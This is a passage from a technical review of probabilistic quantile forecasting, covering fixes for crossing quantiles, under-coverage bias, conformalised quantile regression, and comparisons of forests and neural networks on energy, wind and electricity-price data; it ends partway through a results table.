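In the example, the swap lowers the summed loss by 0.4 × 5 = 2, whatever demand turns out to be. If demand is 110, the summed loss at levels 0.5 and 0.9 falls from 11.5 to 9.5, and if demand is 98, it falls from 3.7 to 1.7. Repeatedly swapping out-of-order neighbours sorts any list, so sorting a crossed forecast always lowers its summed loss. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* contains a theorem to this effect.

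Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007, published in *Econometrica* in 2010), had already proved the related result that sorting never moves an estimated quantile curve further from the true curve, whatever the estimation method or sample size. If the true quantiles in the example are 90, 100 and 110, sorting changes the errors from 5, 5 and 10 loaves to 5, 0 and 5.

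Chernozhukov and colleagues also show that sorting is enough if the model can represent the true quantiles. Crossing then comes from estimation error, and sorting does not change the large-sample behaviour of the estimates. If crossing remains however much data there is, the model is wrong. For example, two straight quantile lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. They recommend a more flexible model in that case.

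Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, objects that sorted estimates no longer minimise the original loss. This is true of a single level, but sorting can lower the sum of the losses across levels. If demand is 110 and the forecasts are 105 for the median and 100 for level 0.9, sorting swaps them. The median's loss rises from 2.5 to 5, but the loss at level 0.9 falls from 9 to 4.5, so the sum falls from 11.5 to 9.5. The sum can even fall below the minimum found in training, because training considers only forecasts the model can produce, and sorting can produce others.

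Chang's alternative is to fit all levels together under the constraint that they stay in order. A constraint can only raise the minimum, so on the training data, if both fits reach their minimum,

$$L_{\text{sorted}}\;\le\;L_{\text{unconstrained}}\;\le\;L_{\text{constrained}}$$

A constrained fit might still do better on new data, but it did worse than sorting in Chang's own simulation, which used 3,000 cases and 100 levels. The root mean squared distance from the true quantiles was 1.12 with sorting and 3.56 with the constraint. The true quantiles in the simulation never cross, so the constraint should add little error, and much of the gap probably comes from his fitting algorithm.

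Chang argues more convincingly that when most forecasts need reordering, sorting reconstructs the forecast rather than just adjusting it. *Crossing penalised CAViaR* (2025), a study of models in which quantiles depend on their own past values, found that sorting improved traditional quantile estimators only slightly and attributed this to misspecification.

Sorting is also safe only if the levels have similar weights in the loss. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) shows that sorting can raise a weighted sum of pinball losses. For levels 0.5 and 0.9, the formulas above imply that sorting never raises this sum if the weight on the 0.9 level is between 0.56 and 5 times the weight on the median. With a weight of 6 and a demand of 90 loaves, sorting the forecasts in the example raises the loss from 13.5 to 14. DeepTCN weights its levels equally, so it avoids this problem.

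Another way to restore order is to replace the crossed values with their average, which gives 95, 102.5 and 102.5. This changes the forecast less than sorting does, but it puts a 40% probability on the single value 102.5. In the share-price study, sorting and averaging both had an average pinball loss of 6.56, compared with 6.66 for the raw forecasts.

### Outputs that cannot cross

A network can also produce its quantiles in a form that keeps them in order. The final layer outputs a base value $b$ for the lowest level and one number $\delta_m$ for each higher level. A function such as the softplus, $\log(1+e^{z})$, makes these numbers positive, and the network adds them up:

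$$\hat q_1=b,\qquad \hat q_j=b+\sum_{m=2}^{j}\log\!\big(1+e^{\delta_m}\big)$$

A base of 95 and two steps of 5 give 95, 100 and 105, and no values of $\delta_m$ can reverse the order. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for traffic forecasts, but applies it to hidden values that a further linear layer turns into forecasts. Negative weights in that layer can put the quantiles in the wrong order. The formula should therefore be the last operation, apart from any rescaling that preserves order.

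In this design, every quantile depends on the lowest one, which is often hard to estimate. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead has the network output the mean of all the quantiles and the gaps between them. The paper proves that the estimates approach the true quantiles at the best possible rate for problems of this kind. It advises against making the gaps positive with a ReLU, which can output exactly zero and make two quantiles equal.

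A third design starts at the median, at position $m$ in the list of levels, and takes non-negative steps outwards:

$$\hat q_j=\hat q_{j-1}+|r_j|\;\;(j>m),\qquad \hat q_j=\hat q_{j+1}-|r_j|\;\;(j<m)$$

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PriceFM*, tested a version of it on electricity prices in 38 European regions. Its average pinball loss was 5.80 and its measured crossing rate was zero, against 5.81 and 5.04% for a standard final layer. The printed formula starts each step from the median instead of the neighbouring quantile. This keeps the 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles above the median, but the formula alone does not guarantee that the 0.9 quantile is above the 0.75 quantile.

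In the share-price study, the median-outward design had a higher loss than sorting (6.96 against 6.56). Yu, Tao and colleagues suggest that an error in one quantile carries over to every quantile further out. The comparison may be unfair to the design, because they started from weights trained for ordinary outputs and kept the same training settings. The averages also mix currencies, and one share priced in pence accounts for about two-thirds of the total. On this evidence, outputs that cannot cross make forecasts coherent but not noticeably more accurate.

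The remaining option is to sort the predicted quantiles during training. *An Efficient Multi Quantile Regression Network* (2024) does this with a sorting operation that passes gradients back to the network, so training accounts for the sorting.

### When separate corrections cause the crossing

Forecasts that start in order can cross when someone corrects them. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, studied forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states, which teams submitted at 23 quantile levels. One team's forecasts for California were too low and their intervals too narrow. A method called the quantile tracker corrects such errors by adding an offset $\theta$ to the forecast at each level $a$ and updating it after every outcome:

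$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(\mathrm{cov}_t-a)$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_t$ is 1 if the outcome was at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. For a single level $a$, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast approaches $a$ in the long run, no matter how the series changes, as long as the errors of the original forecasts are bounded.

Suppose a baker runs the tracker with $\eta = 10$ and forecasts a median of 100 loaves and a 0.9 quantile of 102. Demand is 101. The median was too low, so the tracker raises it by 5 to 105. The 0.9 quantile was high enough, so the tracker lowers it by 1 to 101. The forecasts have now crossed, with the median above the 0.9 quantile. When Ding and colleagues applied the tracker separately to each level of the COVID-19 forecasts, quantiles crossed at 87% of time steps on average.

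Sorting the results before publication lowers the summed pinball loss but does not solve the problem. The tracker's guarantee applies to the unsorted forecasts, which it compares with the outcomes, and not to the sorted ones that are published. Ding and colleagues constructed a series in which at least one level of the sorted forecasts never reaches its target share, whatever the step size.

Their remedy, the multi-level quantile tracker (MultiQT), keeps a hidden value for each level. Before publication, it averages any values that are out of order. It then updates the hidden values according to whether the published forecasts were high enough. In the example, the hidden values are 105 and 101, so the baker publishes 103 for both. If demand is then 102, both published forecasts were high enough, and both hidden values fall to 100. Separate trackers would have raised the 0.9 quantile to 110,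 because 101 was below demand.

Ding and colleagues proved that MultiQT's quantiles never cross and that the right share of outcomes falls below each one in the long run, provided that the original forecasts are in order and their errors are bounded. In tests on epidemic and energy forecasts, MultiQT clearly improved calibration, while the pinball loss stayed about the same or fell slightly. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a forecast can still be too low during every wave of an epidemic and too high between waves.

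### Why upper quantiles tend to be too low

Putting crossed quantiles back in order does little to improve their coverage. In the share-price study, the proportion of outcomes below each forecast differed from the forecast's level by an average of 6.56 percentage points before reordering and 6.39 points after. The tendency of fitted quantiles to cover too little has a different cause from their crossing.

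If demand is again normal with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20, its true 0.9 quantile is 125.6. Suppose a model forecasts this quantile 10 loaves too high on half the days and 10 loaves too low on the other half. Then 96.3% of outcomes fall below the forecasts that are too high, and 78.3% fall below those that are too low. The average is 87.3%, below the intended 90%, even though the forecast errors average zero. Outcomes become rarer further from the centre, so lowering an upper quantile reduces coverage by more than raising it by the same amount increases coverage. At the median of a symmetric distribution, the two effects balance.

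Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out the size of this effect for linear quantile regression with $d$ inputs and $n$ observations. For a level $a$ above 0.5 and a small ratio $d/n$, the share of new outcomes at or below the forecast is approximately

$$a-\Big(a-\tfrac12\Big)\frac{d}{n}$$

The result assumes that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are normally distributed, and the noise does not depend on the inputs. The noise may have any smooth distribution. The model therefore has the correct form, and it is fitted to more observations than it has coefficients, but it still covers too little.

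The formula follows from two errors. Let $f$ be the density of the noise at its $a$-quantile and $f'$ the slope of the density there. Errors in the coefficients scatter the forecasts around the true quantile, with a variance of about $a(1-a)\,d/(n f^2)$. This changes the coverage by half the slope times the variance:

$$\frac{a(1-a)\,f'}{2f^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n}$$

The fitted intercept is also slightly off. Multiplying Bai and colleagues' expression for its error by the density gives a second change:

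$$-\frac{a(1-a)\,f'}{2f^2}\cdot\frac{d}{n}-\Big(a-\tfrac12\Big)\frac{d}{n}$$

The terms with $f$ cancel in the sum, so the noise distribution does not matter. For normal noise at level 0.9, the scatter accounts for about four-fifths of the shortfall.

With 1,000 days of data and 100 inputs, $d/n$ is 0.1, and a forecast at level 0.9 covers about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 86% of outcomes. If the same shortfall formula holds at both ends of a 90% interval, as Bai and colleagues expect, each end misses about 9.5% of outcomes instead of 5%, and the interval covers about 81%. With 10 inputs, it would cover about 89%.

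In their simulations with 100 inputs, the approximation was accurate at level 0.8 for almost all ratios up to 0.5, but at levels 0.9 and 0.95 only for small ratios. It was too pessimistic on real medical spending data, where a linear model with a ratio of 0.2 covered 87% of outcomes and the approximation gives 82%.

### How far this carries over to deep networks

Bai and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers to forecast the 0.9 quantile on six real data sets. The table gives the share of test outcomes at or below the forecast for four of these data sets. "Width" is the number of units in each hidden layer.

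| Data | Cases | Inputs | Linear | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 | Width 512, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| School tests | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Medical spending | 12,628 | 139 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Bike rentals | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |

The last column is for networks in which only the final layer was trained, with the other layers fixed at their random starting values. The shortfall was larger for the wider network on every data set and mostly larger for small data sets, as the theory suggests. The formula predicts the direction of the error but not its size, because a network's weight count is a poor measure of how freely it can adapt to the data. On the bike data, the narrower network has 5,441 weights, or 0.62 per case. The formula gives a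 coverage of about 65%, but the network reached 88.8%. On the crime data, the wider network has nearly 200 weights per case, and the formula gives a negative coverage.

These tests used tabular data with about 1,600 to 14,000 training cases, not time series. DeepTCN trained on up to 200,000 windows, which should reduce the problem. But windows from related series and overlapping dates contain much less information than the same number of independent cases.

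### Rare outcomes, early stopping and change over time

Extreme quantiles are harder to forecast because few outcomes determine them. Among 1,000 days, about 100 have demand above the true 0.9 quantile, but only about 10 have demand above the true 0.99 quantile. A flexible network can learn to raise its 0.99 forecast only for days that resemble those 10 and lower it everywhere else. This reduces the training loss, but next year's extreme days will be different. With 100 inputs, the formula gives a coverage of 94.1% at level 0.99, so demand would exceed the forecast about six times as often as it should. This is only a rough guide, since the model has ten times as many coefficients as there are outcomes above the quantile.

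Training for too long can make a model fit every training outcome exactly. Its 0.1 and 0.9 forecasts for each training day then coincide, because both equal that day's outcome. Bai and colleagues proved that if a linear model with many more coefficients than observations is trained to this point by gradient descent, and the noise is symmetric, about 50% of new outcomes fall below its forecast at *every* quantile level.

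Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, prevents the worst of this. But stopping too early can also leave the outer quantiles too close to the centre. The expected pinball loss changes at the rate $F(q)-\tau$ as the forecast $q$ rises. For a 0.99 forecast that starts near the median, this rate is −0.49, but once the forecast reaches the true 0.95 quantile, it is only −0.04. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the forecast very slowly from there towards the 0.99 quantile, although optimisers that rescale the gradients may speed it up. A network has one stopping point for all its levels, usually chosen by their summed loss, and the best point for the median may not be the best for the 0.99 quantile. Bai and colleagues did not test early stopping, so the size of this effect is unclear.

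Changes in the series over time can cause under-coverage even with unlimited past data. Suppose a baker's 90% interval is exactly right for a standard deviation of 20 loaves, and the standard deviation then rises to 26. The same interval now covers 79% of outcomes. If the standard deviation instead falls to 14, the interval covers 98%, so a series that alternates between 26 and 14 would average slightly below 90% coverage. If the standard deviation stays at 20 but average demand rises by 10 loaves, coverage falls to 86%.

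More data or a smaller network would reduce estimation error but would not help here. Corrections based on recent misses, such as MultiQT or conformalised quantile regression on a recent held-out period, can address both problems, but only after the misses have happened.

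## How do forests and convolutional networks compare on the same series?

In *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022) trained a quantile regression forest, a convolutional network modelled on DeepTCN and a recurrent network on the same eleven series, and applied the same correction to all three. Neither Meinshausen nor Chen and colleagues tested a forest against a convolutional network. Two studies of wind forecasts, from 2020 and 2021, compared forests with other kinds of network.

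### Eleven series and three models

All the series are hourly. Five record the electricity use of Portuguese customers, and three record that of an industrial user, a household and a holiday cabin in Norway. The others are the output of a solar farm and a wind farm in Texas, and air temperatures from a German research institute. The models read one week of data and forecast the next 24 hours, except for temperature, where they read one day and forecast six hours. For some series, the models also used weather data.

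Each model learned to predict the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles, and the outer two form a 90% interval. The convolutional network has DeepTCN's residual blocks and a final layer that outputs all three quantiles. The table gives each model's coverage and its average interval width as a fraction of the series' range, averaged over ten runs.

| Series | Forest | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
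|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, customer 250 | 69.6% / 0.167 | 71.8% / 0.165 | 67.5% / 0.127 |
| Portugal, customer 77 | 58.9% / 0.124 | 61.8% / 0.144 | 73.9% / 0.134 |
| Portugal, customer 50 | 76.6% / 0.193 | 75.8% / 0.211 | 83.8% / 0.242 |
| Portugal, customer 90 | 71.3% / 0.195 | 81.6% / 0.232 | 61.0% / 0.153 |
| Portugal, customer 27 | 79.0% / 0.147 | 89.8% / 0.240 | 80.0% / 0.184 |
| Norway, industry | 84.7% / 0.187 | 92.7% / 0.293 | 92.3% / 0.241 |
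| Norway, household | 76.4% / 0.157 | 90.4% / 0.360 | 90.0% / 0.279 |
| Norway, cabin | 82.2% / 0.204 | 86.1% / 0.447 | 90.3% / 0.275 |
| Solar power | 86.3% / 0.298 | 84.0% / 0.334 | 91.0% / 0.365 |
| Wind power | 74.4% / 0.598 | 77.5% / 0.682 | 89.4% / 0.713 |
| Temperature | 93.1% / 0.365 | 68.4% / 0.170 | 82.0% / 0.198 |
| Mean | 77.5% / 0.240 | 80.0% / 0.298 | 81.9% / 0.265 |

All three models covered too few outcomes on average. The convolutional network's coverage was closer to 90% than the forest's on eight of the eleven series, but the forest's intervals were narrower on nine. On two series, customer 50 and solar power, the forest's intervals were both narrower and more reliable.

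If outcomes are normally distributed, an interval with 80.0% coverage is roughly 6% wider than one with 77.5%. The convolutional network's intervals were 24% wider than the forest's, which is more than the extra coverage justifies. The household and the cabin account for about two-thirds of that difference in width. The recurrent network's intervals were 10% wider than the forest's, which is about what their higher coverage would require.

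Jensen and colleagues combine coverage $C$ and average width $W$ in a single score, for which higher is better:

$$(1-W)\,e^{-30\,(C-0.9)^2}$$

On this score, the recurrent network averages 0.51, the convolutional network 0.47 and the forest 0.44. But the score depends only on average coverage and average width, so it isn't proper. One interval in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation shrank to a point whenever uncertainty was greatest, and this score would rank it above the true quantiles. The study reports no pinball loss or interval score, either of which would have ranked the models more fairly.

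Changes in the data over time may explain some of the low coverage. The Portuguese data are split into 12 months each for training, validation and testing. If these periods are consecutive, a full year separates the training data from the test data. On these five series, the forest covered an average of 71% of outcomes, the convolutional network 76% and the recurrent network 73%. The Norwegian test months alternate with the validation months in the year right after training, and average coverage there was 81% for the forest, 90% for the convolutional network and 91% for the recurrent network. However, the solar and wind data have the same 12-month split as the Portuguese data, and the recurrent network still covered 91% of outcomes on solar and 89% on wind.

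### A forest of ten trees

The forest's coverage is low because Jensen and colleagues grew only ten trees and kept splitting until the leaves were pure or held fewer than two cases. The forecast distribution for a new hour then consists of about ten past outcomes, each with a weight of 10%, so its 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are the smallest and largest of the ten.

If these ten outcomes were independent draws from the correct distribution, the interval would cover 9/11, or about 82%, of outcomes, by the same ranking argument as for a leaf of five similar days. Some programs interpolate between neighbouring values, which moves both ends inwards and lowers the coverage to about 74% if the distribution is uniform. The forest's average coverage of 77.5% lies between these figures.

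With 500 draws, the two quantiles would be the 25th and 475th values, and the coverage would be 90%. In a real forest, different trees often pick the same past cases, so 500 trees provide fewer than 500 independent draws. But the calculation suggests that the low coverage comes mostly from the number of trees, not from a weakness of quantile regression forests.

The small number of trees also makes the forest's intervals too narrow. For a normal distribution, the interval from ten draws is narrower than the correct one by an average of 6% without interpolation and 21% with it. On that basis, a larger forest's intervals would have had an average width of about 0.26 to 0.30, with better coverage. This is still no wider than the convolutional network's 0.30.

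The networks had an advantage in tuning. Jensen and colleagues used a random search to tune them for each series but describe only one set of forest settings, although leaf size and the number of inputs tried at each split can strongly affect a forest's quantiles. The convolutional network was also at a disadvantage because it learned from one series at a time, whereas DeepTCN is designed to learn from many related series, and because the search chose small networks with 2 to 32 filters per layer.

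### Conformalised quantile regression

Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced a general remedy for low coverage in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). It measures how far past outcomes fell outside the intervals and moves the ends of future intervals accordingly. It works with any model that forecasts a lower quantile $l(x)$ and an upper quantile $u(x)$, including forests and networks. The steps for an interval with a nominal level of $1-\alpha$ are:

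1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the quantile model to the training set only.
3. Give each case in the calibration set a score, which is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside:

$$E_i=\max\big\{\,l(x_i)-y_i,\;\; y_i-u(x_i)\,\big\}$$

4. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $c$.
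5. Forecast the interval from $l(x)-c$ to $u(x)+c$ for every new case.

Suppose a baker wants an 80% interval and has set aside nine days for calibration.

| Day | Forecast interval | Demand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–120 | 97 | −17 |
| 2 | 85–125 | 131 | 6 |
| 3 | 60–90 | 64 | −4 |
| 4 | 90–140 | 118 | −22 |
| 5 | 70–105 | 61 | 9 |
| 6 | 100–150 | 153 | 3 |
| 7 | 75–110 | 102 | −8 |
| 8 | 95–135 | 149 | 14 |
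| 9 | 65–95 | 83 | −12 |

Only five of the nine outcomes fell inside their intervals. Since 0.8 × 10 = 8, the correction is the eighth-smallest score, which is 9. If the model forecasts 80 to 125 loaves for tomorrow, the corrected interval is 71 to 134. If the original intervals had been too wide, the eighth-smallest score would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed them.

The method works because of the same ranking argument that explains the ten-tree forest. If tomorrow and the nine calibration days are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, tomorrow's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 8/10 probability of being at most the eighth-smallest calibration score, which is exactly when the corrected interval contains tomorrow's demand. This holds even if the quantile model is bad, though a bad model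 leads to wide intervals.

The correction adds the same number of loaves every day, so intervals that were wider on some days than others stay that way. If the model's intervals are too narrow on Fridays and too wide on Mondays, the correction does not fix either problem.

Calibration also leaves less data for training. In their comparison of interval methods, Dewolf and colleagues used half of the training set for calibration. Following a suggestion by Romano and colleagues, they also trained the network on less extreme quantiles than the interval needs. For a 90% interval, they trained it on the levels 0.1 and 0.9 and relied on the correction to widen the interval. This keeps the guarantee but can make the intervals wider than necessary if the levels are badly chosen.

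### An ensemble version for time series

Hourly electricity data are not exchangeable, since today's errors tend to resemble yesterday's and winter errors can differ from summer ones. Jensen and colleagues therefore combined conformalised quantile regression with EnbPI, a method that Xu and Xie published in 2021 to put intervals around point forecasts of time series. Their version works as follows:

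1. Cut the training series into three consecutive blocks and fit a quantile model to each.
2. For every training hour, average the quantile forecasts of the two models that did not train on its block. Record separately how far the outcome lies below the lower forecast and above the upper one, with a negative number if it lies on the inner side.
3. To forecast the next day, average the quantiles of all three models and move each end by a high quantile of its own scores.
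4. After each day, replace the 24 oldest scores with the 24 new ones, without retraining the models.

This procedure uses almost the whole training series for both fitting and calibration, but each model learns from only a third of it. In theory, coverage is approximately correct without exchangeability if the errors follow a stable pattern and the dependence between them fades over time.

Scoring the two ends separately keeps a small error at one end from masking a large error at the other, but it can widen the intervals. For an 80% interval, 10% of outcomes may fall beyond each end, so the baker needs the score at position 0.9 × 10 = 9 for each end. These scores are 9 loaves at the lower end and 14 at the upper end, so the interval is 71 to 139 instead of 71 to 134. For a 90% interval, the algorithm in the paper uses the 0.9 quantile of the scores at each end, which would let 10% of outcomes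 fall beyond each end. The actual coverage was close to 90%, so the program probably used 0.95.

The daily update adapts slowly. A year of training data yields about 8,250 scores for each end of the interval, so one day replaces 0.3% of them and a month replaces 9%. If a customer installs a heat pump, the intervals will be too narrow for months unless the errors become large enough for a few of them to shift the 0.95 quantile.

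### How much width the correction added

The next table gives averages over the eleven series. The last column is for EnbPI, which puts a margin of the same width around every point forecast for a day.

| Model | Uncorrected quantiles | Corrected quantiles | Point forecast with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 77.5% / 0.240 | 92.3% / 0.346 | 93.0% / 0.387 |
| Convolutional network | 80.0% / 0.298 | 90.4% / 0.365 | 92.4% / 0.446 |
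| Recurrent network | 81.9% / 0.265 | 90.5% / 0.316 | 91.7% / 0.410 |

Correction widened the intervals by 44% for the forest, 23% for the convolutional network and 19% for the recurrent network. The forest's increase is close to the 46% that a normal interval would need for the same rise in coverage, from 77.5% to 92.3%. The networks needed slightly less extra width than the same calculation predicts for their gains in coverage.

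After the correction, the forest had narrower intervals and higher coverage than the convolutional network. Its intervals were narrower on six of the eleven series, and on five of these they also covered more outcomes. The recurrent network had the narrowest intervals on average.

Quantile forecasts were most useful for solar power, where uncertainty is much smaller at night than at midday. The corrected intervals had widths of 0.31 for the forest, 0.46 for the convolutional network and 0.35 for the recurrent network, compared with 0.62, 0.79 and 0.63 for the fixed margins. For some of the Portuguese customers, whose demand varies by similar amounts throughout the day, quantile forecasts and fixed margins were about equally good.

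These averages do not isolate the effect of the correction, because the corrected forecasts come from three models that each trained on a third of the data. The networks also had different settings. For eight of the series, the search appears to have chosen convolutional networks without dilation, the feature that lets DeepTCN read a long history. Jensen and colleagues isolated the correction only for the recurrent network on three series, where they compared the three models' averaged quantiles before and after correction. Tuning had also changed the quantile levels that these models forecast.

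| Series | Quantile levels | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, customer 77 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 52.4% / 0.109 | 90.0% / 0.249 |
| Norway, industry | 0.10 and 0.80 | 55.0% / 0.157 | 90.0% / 0.296 |
| Solar power | 0.09 and 0.89 | 72.4% / 0.272 | 90.0% / 0.354 |

For customer 77, the correction more than doubled the width of the intervals. Part of this widening made up for coverage lost by training on smaller blocks, since a single recurrent network trained on the whole year had covered 73.9% of outcomes. For the Norwegian industrial user, the single network already covered 92.3% with a width of 0.241, so the whole procedure made the intervals 23% wider without improving coverage.

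The forest's intervals for the Norwegian household grew from 0.157 to 0.457, and coverage rose from 76.4% to 94.9%. The likely reason is the three-block design, which trained each forest on only four months of the year. A forest trained only on summer data cannot forecast the high demand of a cold January, and its errors on the winter months widen the intervals for the whole year. SARIMA, a baseline in Jensen and colleagues' comparison, covered 89.4% of outcomes for this household with a width of 0.148, which was better than any other method, corrected or not.

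### Wind gusts in Germany

Weather services run a simulation of the atmosphere many times with slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. This spread is usually too small, so statistical models correct the forecasts. In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2021) tested eight such models on forecasts of gusts at 175 German weather stations, up to 21 hours ahead. They trained the models on data from December 2010 through 2015 and tested them on 2016. The forest and the networks took about 60 weather variables from the simulations as inputs, but no past gust measurements.

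Schulz and Lerch grew a separate forest for each station and each hour ahead, with 1,000 trees and a minimum node size of 5. They also tried a single forest for all stations, but it was less accurate and needed more computing. For the networks, they trained one model per hour ahead on all stations together and gave each station an embedding, as DeepTCN does for products. The networks have two ordinary hidden layers and no convolutions.

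The three types of network differ in their output. One gives the parameters of a truncated logistic distribution, and another gives the probabilities of 20 ranges of wind speed. The third, the Bernstein quantile network, outputs a whole curve of quantiles:

$$Q(\tau\mid x)=\sum_{j=0}^{12}\alpha_j(x)\binom{12}{j}\tau^{\,j}(1-\tau)^{12-j}$$

A softplus function keeps the steps between the coefficients positive, so the quantiles cannot cross. Training minimises the average pinball loss over 99 levels, and the user can then read off the quantile at any level.

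The table gives the results in metres per second, for intervals with a nominal level of 90.5%.

| Method | CRPS | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather simulations, uncorrected | 1.33 | 2.85 | 47.9% |
| Boosted regression | 0.88 | 5.24 | 91.0% |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.87 | 5.41 | 91.4% |
| Network, histogram | 0.86 | 5.07 | 90.2% |
| Network, logistic distribution | 0.84 | 5.05 | 91.5% |
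| Network, quantile curve | 0.84 | 4.94 | 90.4% |

Unlike the ten-tree forest, this forest covered slightly more outcomes than it should have. The quantile network's CRPS was 3% lower and its intervals were 9% narrower. The difference in CRPS is small but consistent. In separate tests for each combination of station and hour ahead, the quantile network was significantly better than the forest in 80% of cases and significantly worse in 5%. A network was the best method at 162 of the 175 stations. Most of the other 13 are in the mountains or on the coast, where a model fitted to one station may be better at learning local errors.

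Part of the difference in width may arise because the forest averages the distributions of its trees, while Schulz and Lerch averaged the quantiles of ten networks.

### Wind speeds in the Netherlands

The 2020 Dutch study by Veldkamp and colleagues gave a different result for ordinary networks. They trained every model on all 46 stations together. Their forest had 500 trees and a minimum leaf size of 30, which they chose by cross-validation. Their convolutional networks applied filters to maps of the forecast wind speed around each station, whereas DeepTCN applies them to past values. The most accurate network used a map of 60 by 60 grid points, about 150 km on each side. The other models received only the mean, maximum and minimum of the forecasts near the station.

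Each model trained on two of the three available winters, in all three combinations, and forecast a later period. The table gives the average CRPS.

| Method | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.809 |
| Ordinary network on the residuals of a linear model | 0.786 |
| Forest | 0.779 |
| Forest on the residuals of a linear model | 0.780 |
| Convolutional network on the residuals of a linear model | 0.725 |

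The forest was better than the ordinary network, even though the networks had the slight advantage of using the remaining winter to decide when to stop training. When Veldkamp and colleagues trained the models on all three winters, the convolutional network had a CRPS of 0.731, 6% lower than the forest's 0.776. It was better at almost all stations, though usually by a small margin.

The forest was better calibrated for the probability that the wind would exceed 5 or 10 metres per second, but the convolutional network was sharper. The linear model may have reduced the network's accuracy somewhat at low speeds, as it probably did the forest's. At 15 metres per second, which the wind exceeded in only 1% of the test cases, the forest was both less well calibrated and less sharp.

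### Why the rankings differ

The models in the three studies had very different amounts of data. The case counts for the wind studies are estimates based on the number of days and stations.

| Study | Cases per forest | Cases per network | Forest settings | Better average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, solar, wind power, temperature (2022) | one series, usually a year | the same | 10 trees, leaves of one case | Forest, against the convolutional network after correction |
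| German gusts (2021) | about 1,800 | about 320,000 | 1,000 trees, node size 5 | Networks, by 3% |
| Dutch wind speeds (2020) | about 17,000 | the same | 500 trees, leaves of 30 | Forest against ordinary network, convolutional network against forest |

The two wind studies suggest that ordinary networks need a lot of data to beat a forest, because they did worse than the forest with about 17,000 cases and better with about 320,000. The networks in the German study could use data from all the stations, as their embeddings let them learn what the stations have in common while still adjusting to each one. The forest couldn't make good use of the same data, since a single forest for all stations did worse than separate ones. Learning across series is also an advantage of DeepTCN when a company has thousands of related series, but it doesn't help with a single series and a year of data, as in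 the study by Jensen and colleagues.

Much of the convolutional network's advantage in the Dutch study came from its inputs. The ordinary network lost to the forest, but the convolutional network, which took the map as input, beat it. A forest cannot easily use a map with 3,600 grid points, because each split uses only one of them. For an hourly series, the corresponding input is the recent history, and one week is only 168 values. Splits on individual past values, such as the same hour yesterday, may then be almost as informative as learned filters. Adding inputs can also harm a forest, as in the German study, where including the spread of every weather variable made its intervals too wide and its forecasts less accurate. Schulz and Lerch suggest that this happens because splits that can choose only among irrelevant inputs fit noise.

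All these results are several years old, and both methods in the 2022 comparison would probably do better today. The forest had only ten trees, and growing several hundred takes little computing. Jensen and colleagues trained the convolutional network on windows of the series, while Potosnak and colleagues found in 2025 that forking-sequences training greatly improved convolutional forecasters. The ranking for German gusts may also have changed, because the weather service replaced or substantially updated its simulation in 2017, 2018 and 2021. Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, tested the networks on data from 2020 and from 2022 to 2023, but compared them only with regression methods, not with a forest.

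## What do average scores hide about extreme values?

The comparisons of forests and networks so far rest mostly on averages over thousands of cases, only a tiny share of which are extreme. Agrawal and O'Sullivan forecast next-day electricity prices in Great Britain and also scored the forecasts separately for very high and negative prices. A quantile regression forest and a recurrent network scored nearly the same over the whole year, but in the most expensive hours the forest's intervals contained six times as many prices as the network's.

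### A near tie over the year

In the British day-ahead auction, traders buy and sell power for each hour of the following day. The median price changed little between 2023 and 2025, but the highest annual price rose from £260 per megawatt-hour in 2023 to £430 in 2024 and £620 in 2025. Agrawal and O'Sullivan forecast all 8,759 hourly prices of 2025 at eleven quantile levels, using only information available by 9:20 the previous morning. They refitted the models every week.

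Their forest had 500 trees, a leaf size of 5 and 34 inputs, including forecasts of demand and wind power, gas prices and past electricity prices. They trained it on the latest 364 days. The network follows the direct design of Wen and colleagues and has no convolutions. One part processes the previous day's 24 prices, and another processes the coming day's 24 hours in order, using what is already known about them. Agrawal and O'Sullivan trained a separate network for each quantile level, whereas DeepTCN shares most of its weights across levels. They used three random starts per level, so each weekly update required 33 networks. They trained the networks on the latest 728 days because the network had done better with the longer window in earlier tests.

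The table includes two simpler methods, a linear quantile regression and the distribution of the past year's prices at the same hour of the day. The intervals have a nominal level of 90%, and the CRPS, width and interval score are in pounds per megawatt-hour.

| Model | CRPS | Coverage | Width | Interval score | Coverage below £0 | Coverage above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices, same hour | 15.55 | 86.4% | 92.7 | 147.4 | 0% | 0% |
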